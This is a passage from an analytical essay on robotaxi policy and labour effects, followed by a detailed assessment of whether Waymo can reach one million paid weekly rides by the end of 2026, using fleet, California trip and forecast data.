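Fortune (2026) quotes Mawakana as saying that "we haven't eliminated jobs" in the markets Waymo has served for several years. The article also mentions new work such as changing tires and calibrating sensors. Her statement is hard to disprove, mainly because a ride-hail driver who gets fewer requests keeps the same account, so no layoff appears in the statistics.

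Uber and Lyft expect human drivers and robotaxis to work side by side. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that he expected to need more human drivers for another five to seven years, but that replacing them would become a real issue in 10 to 15. Lyft argues that robotaxis will enlarge the market. Gridwise cites an S&P Global forecast that robotaxis won't overtake human drivers in the United States until about 2041. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little confidence, and Uber and Lyft have an interest in keeping their drivers from leaving early.

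One lasting advantage of human drivers is that they bring their own cars. A robotaxi company that wants to serve everyone on New Year's Eve has to own enough cars for that night and pay for them all year. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports that platforms like Uber remain more profitable and adaptable for now. If that lasts, robotaxis may take the steady daytime business and leave the peaks to human drivers. Part-time drivers could do fairly well working only peak hours, but someone who drives 50 hours a week could not.

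Unions want more protection than that. The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, have campaigned for laws, including the ordinance that stalled in Boston, that would require a trained human in every self-driving vehicle. Such a rule would effectively ban driverless rides, and riders would lose whatever safety benefit the cars bring.

Drivers in Atlanta have asked for less. They rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition to regulate Waymo, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In August, their union proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help for drivers who leave the business. The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the Atlanta airport.

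With about 200 cars each giving 12 to 20 rides a day, the fee would raise only $0.4 million to $1.5 million a year, enough to retrain roughly 90 to 300 drivers at $5,000 each. It wouldn't slow Waymo down, because a dollar is a small part of the fare. The policy would be cheap to try, and the money would grow with the number of robotaxis. In 2016, Massachusetts put a similar 20-cent fee on Uber and Lyft trips and set aside 5 cents of it for the taxi industry.

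The airport ban would probably help drivers more in the short run, since airports are a dependable source of passengers. It may also be easier to adopt, because Atlanta owns its airport but has little power under Georgia law over driverless cars on its streets.

A cap on the number of robotaxis would protect drivers more directly, and cities have used caps on taxis for decades. But a cap would also protect whichever robotaxi company enters the market first. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues for letting any company enter and charging for the harm the cars do, such as congestion and pollution. That would probably serve riders better than a cap, because companies would have to compete, but it wouldn't help drivers unless a city spent some of the money on them.

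Drivers in California may be able to bargain for compensation instead. A state law that took effect in January 2026 lets them unionize and negotiate with companies like Uber and Lyft, even though they are contractors. They could ask for a share of what those companies earn from robotaxis on their apps. But Waymo takes its California bookings through its own app, so the company taking most of the trips wouldn't be part of those negotiations.

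## Can Waymo reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026?

Waymo will almost certainly not reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In late November it was probably giving around 600,000 rides a week, so it would have to grow by two-thirds in five weeks. The service is still growing, but much more slowly than when Waymo set the goal.

### What Waymo promised

Mawakana had already stated the goal in late 2025, when Waymo served five cities. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes her saying "you should expect us to be offering one million trips per week" by the end of 2026. Waymo was a little more cautious that December, when its *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as "on a path" to that number.

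Mawakana gave the strictest version of the target in a Bloomberg interview on February 11, 2026, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. According to Claims Journal, she said Waymo would reach more than 1 million paid weekly rides in the United States by the end of the year. Free rides and rides in any service Waymo might launch abroad would therefore not count.

Alphabet's chief executive has since said little about the goal. In July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) mentioned that public riders could now use the Ojai van, but gave no weekly ride figure and didn't repeat the goal. In October he gave a distance instead, more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). The latest national ride figure is from November 17, when a Waymo spokesperson, quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch, said the service handled "over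 half a million trips each week". That is nearly what Pichai said in April. Waymo doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn or revised the goal.

The mileage figure was already out of date when Pichai used it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, and its California cars drove another 33.3 million from July to September, so it must have passed 300 million well before he spoke. "Over half a million" rides could be just as out of date. But Waymo has usually been quick to announce good ride numbers, and with a public goal of one million, it would have had strong reason to announce 700,000 if it had reached that level.

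### What a million rides would take

To reach a million rides a week by the end of December, Waymo would have to grow about 9% a month from its 400,000 in early February, or about 8% a month from its 500,000 in late March (2^(1/9) ≈ 1.08). Its previous doubling, from 250,000 to 500,000, took eleven months, or about 6.5% a month.

The goal was therefore ambitious in March but not absurd. If Waymo kept growing at 6.5% a month, it would end the year at about 880,000 rides a week and reach a million in late February 2027. The goal looked harder in absolute terms, because Waymo needed to add about 56,000 weekly rides every month, after adding about 23,000 a month during the previous doubling. At that earlier pace, it would end 2026 at roughly 705,000.

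Waymo also needed far more cars. At March's estimated 137 rides per car per week, a million weekly rides would require about 7,300 cars. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) puts the number at about 7,200, assuming 20 trips per car per day. Calculating rides per car from the older count of 3,067 cars would lower the requirement to about 6,100.

In November Waymo had about 4,000 cars according to the press, or 4,488 according to its latest recalls. At March's rate per car, 4,488 cars would provide about 615,000 rides a week. To reach a million, each car would have to average 32 rides a day, while California's cars averaged about 24 in their record month. FutureSearch cites a theoretical ceiling of around 40, but the cars are already busy at peak hours, so many of the extra rides would have to come when few people want to travel.

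### What happened after April

California's trip data show a fall in late spring, a weak summer and a strong September. The figures come from Hubbard, except for May's, which is the second-quarter total minus April and June.

| Month in 2026 | California rides a week | Freeway rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,400 | Yes |
| May | about 325,000 | Until May 19 |
| June | 315,000 | No |
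| July and August | 288,000 | From July 29, returning gradually |
| September | 357,000 | Yes |

Rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% higher than in April. Growth over those five months averaged about 1.6% a month, a fifth of the rate needed to reach the goal.

The national total for September was probably between 550,000 and 600,000 rides a week. If rides outside California had stayed at March's level of about 190,000, the total would have been just under 550,000. Those rides had probably increased, since Waymo had opened service in four more metropolitan areas by then and added cars in several others. If California's share of rides had fallen to 60%, the total would have been 595,000.

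Only mileage figures are available for November. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by November 24, an increase of roughly 50%. Rides grew by less than that if the cars drove more miles per ride. In California, miles per ride rose by 22% from the second quarter to the third, mostly because of empty driving. If the same happened nationally, 50% more miles would mean about 23% more rides, or roughly 615,000 a week. This matches the estimate based on the number of cars, but both estimates are rough, so the agreement may be luck. FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week.

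### Why growth slowed

The freeway closures are the easiest explanation to test. When California's rides fell in May and June, Hubbard suggested that the freeway pause might be responsible and proposed checking the next data release to see whether rides rebounded and the average trip got longer again. Rides did rebound, and the average trip rose from 3.93 miles to 4.25.

That supports the freeway explanation but doesn't establish how much of the fall it explains. The average trip in the third quarter was longer than the 4.0 miles recorded in May, although freeways were closed to the public for the first four weeks of the quarter. Hubbard thinks a larger service area and airport trips probably contributed too. Rides were also 13% lower in July and August than in April, which is a large drop to attribute to the loss of freeway access, since opening freeways in November 2025 had produced no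 visible surge. Because the figure combines July and August, it doesn't show whether rides had begun to recover in August, when freeway access was coming back.

A shortage of cars can't explain the weak summer, because the fleet kept growing while rides fell. In September, Waymo gave 24% more rides a week in California than in July and August, but the fleet hadn't grown nearly that much, so Waymo must have had cars to spare over the summer.

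Waymo had too few cars to reach a million rides a week. Recall filings imply that it added only about 100 cars a month between April and November, compared with the 265 to 300 a month that FutureSearch cites from press reports. With few Jaguars left to convert, growth depended on the Ojai van. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) put only about 300 Ojais in the commercial fleet in August, although around 950 stood at the Mesa plant that month, according to FutureSearch. Part of the delay was regulatory, because Waymo began charging for Ojai rides in Phoenix on July 29 but had to wait for the CPUC's approval on August 14 to do so in California. Even with all 950 on the road, the fleet would have been about 5,100 cars, enough for roughly 700,000 rides a week.

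Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would give about 1.1 million rides a week at March's rate of rides per car. But if the November recall count is right, Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year to reach 8,000, which is more than its whole fleet in February. New cars also take time to build up ridership. FutureSearch expects the first paid ride in a Hyundai around July 2027, too late to help.

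New cities were unlikely to supply many of the additional rides. In the September fleet table that Herger reproduces, the seven smallest areas had perhaps 400 cars in total. At 12 rides a day each, those cars would provide about 34,000 rides a week, or 7% of the half million that Waymo needed to add.

Waymo has expanded its service area much faster than its fleet. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo expanded in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week in late October. The service area grew by about 70% between April and October, while the number of cars grew by less than 20% between April and November. A bigger service area attracts customers but spreads the cars more thinly, so more of them have to drive further to each pickup.

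Weak demand is the hardest explanation to judge. Idle capacity in summer suggests that Waymo had too few customers at the prices it charged. Some of the summer dip may be seasonal, but last year's figures can't confirm or rule that out because the unrest in Los Angeles depressed rides in the same months. September's record would be hard to explain if the market had run out of customers.

Doubling would still have required Waymo to win a much larger share of its main markets. It already took about 15% of ride-hail spending in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in June. Twice as many rides at the same prices would raise that to between 26% (if all the extra rides were new trips) and 30% (if they all came from Uber and Lyft). Waymo might manage that eventually, but probably not in nine months while charging more than Uber and Lyft.

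Waymo had more interruptions in November. It had stopped freeway rides nationwide by the 17th, and storms forced it to pause Bay Area service from November 23 until a gradual restart on the 25th. The freeway suspension could last much longer than the storm pause, as FutureSearch doesn't expect paid freeway rides to resume in California until around May 2027.

### What the forecasters expect

FutureSearch has published six forecasts of the weekly ride figure that Alphabet will report on its next earnings call, in late January or early February 2027. The forecaster worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020 but uses only public information.

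| Forecast date in 2026 | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| May | 775,000 | 500,000–1,150,000 |
| August 6 | 765,000 | 590,000–1,030,000 |
| August 20 | 713,000 | 537,000–1,000,000 |
| October 16 | 750,000 | 550,000–980,000 |
| November 14 | 770,000 | 520,000–1,060,000 |
| November 26 | 650,000 | 510,000–880,000 |

The median fell by 120,000 over twelve days in November. In that time, the freeway order became public, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, and a spokesperson repeated the old half-million figure.

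The latest forecast gives about a 1-in-14 chance that Alphabet will report a million weekly rides. The same page gives a 15–20% chance to a "bull case" in which Waymo reaches a million, but that estimate is probably left over from an earlier version. Even 1 in 14 seems too high, given how few cars Waymo has.

These forecasts are for the figure Alphabet announces, which could differ from actual ridership. Alphabet might say "over half a million" again in January even if Waymo were giving 650,000 rides a week, or it might wait for a rounder number.

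Herger is far more optimistic, but his estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly much too high. It would have put Waymo at about 920,000 rides a week in September, close to the goal. Hubbard takes a middle position, saying that Waymo is still growing in California but has made only a modest gain since spring.

### A late target or a stalled service?

Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September than a year earlier, so its service there has not stalled. It also has more cars, more territory and, after the October loan, more money than it did in March. Hong (2026), in *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter*, reports that Waymo lists 15 more American cities as "up next".

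But calling the target merely late assumes that growth will pick up again, and the ride data don't yet show that it has. If Waymo was giving 600,000 rides a week in late November, it had added only about 12,500 a month since March, roughly half its earlier pace. The date it reaches a million depends heavily on what happens next:

| Assumption from late November 2026 | One million rides a week |
|---|---|
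| Fleet grows steadily to 20,000 by the end of 2027, and cars stay as busy as in March | February 2027 |
| Rides grow 6.5% a month, as in the previous doubling | Summer 2027 |
| Rides grow by 12,500 a month, as since March | Mid-2029 |

The first date is very optimistic, because Waymo would have to start adding more than 1,100 cars a month immediately and find passengers for all of them. The last is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that every year will have as many interruptions as 2026 and that the new vans will make no difference. Some time between mid-2027 and the end of 2028 seems more likely, provided Waymo gets the cars it has planned for.

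Waymo's California report for the fourth quarter, due around the end of January, will be the next good evidence. If rides kept rising in October and early November, before the freeway closure, September was probably the start of a recovery. If they fell back toward April's level, September may have been an unusually good month, and the slowdown would be a more serious problem than missing the year-end target.
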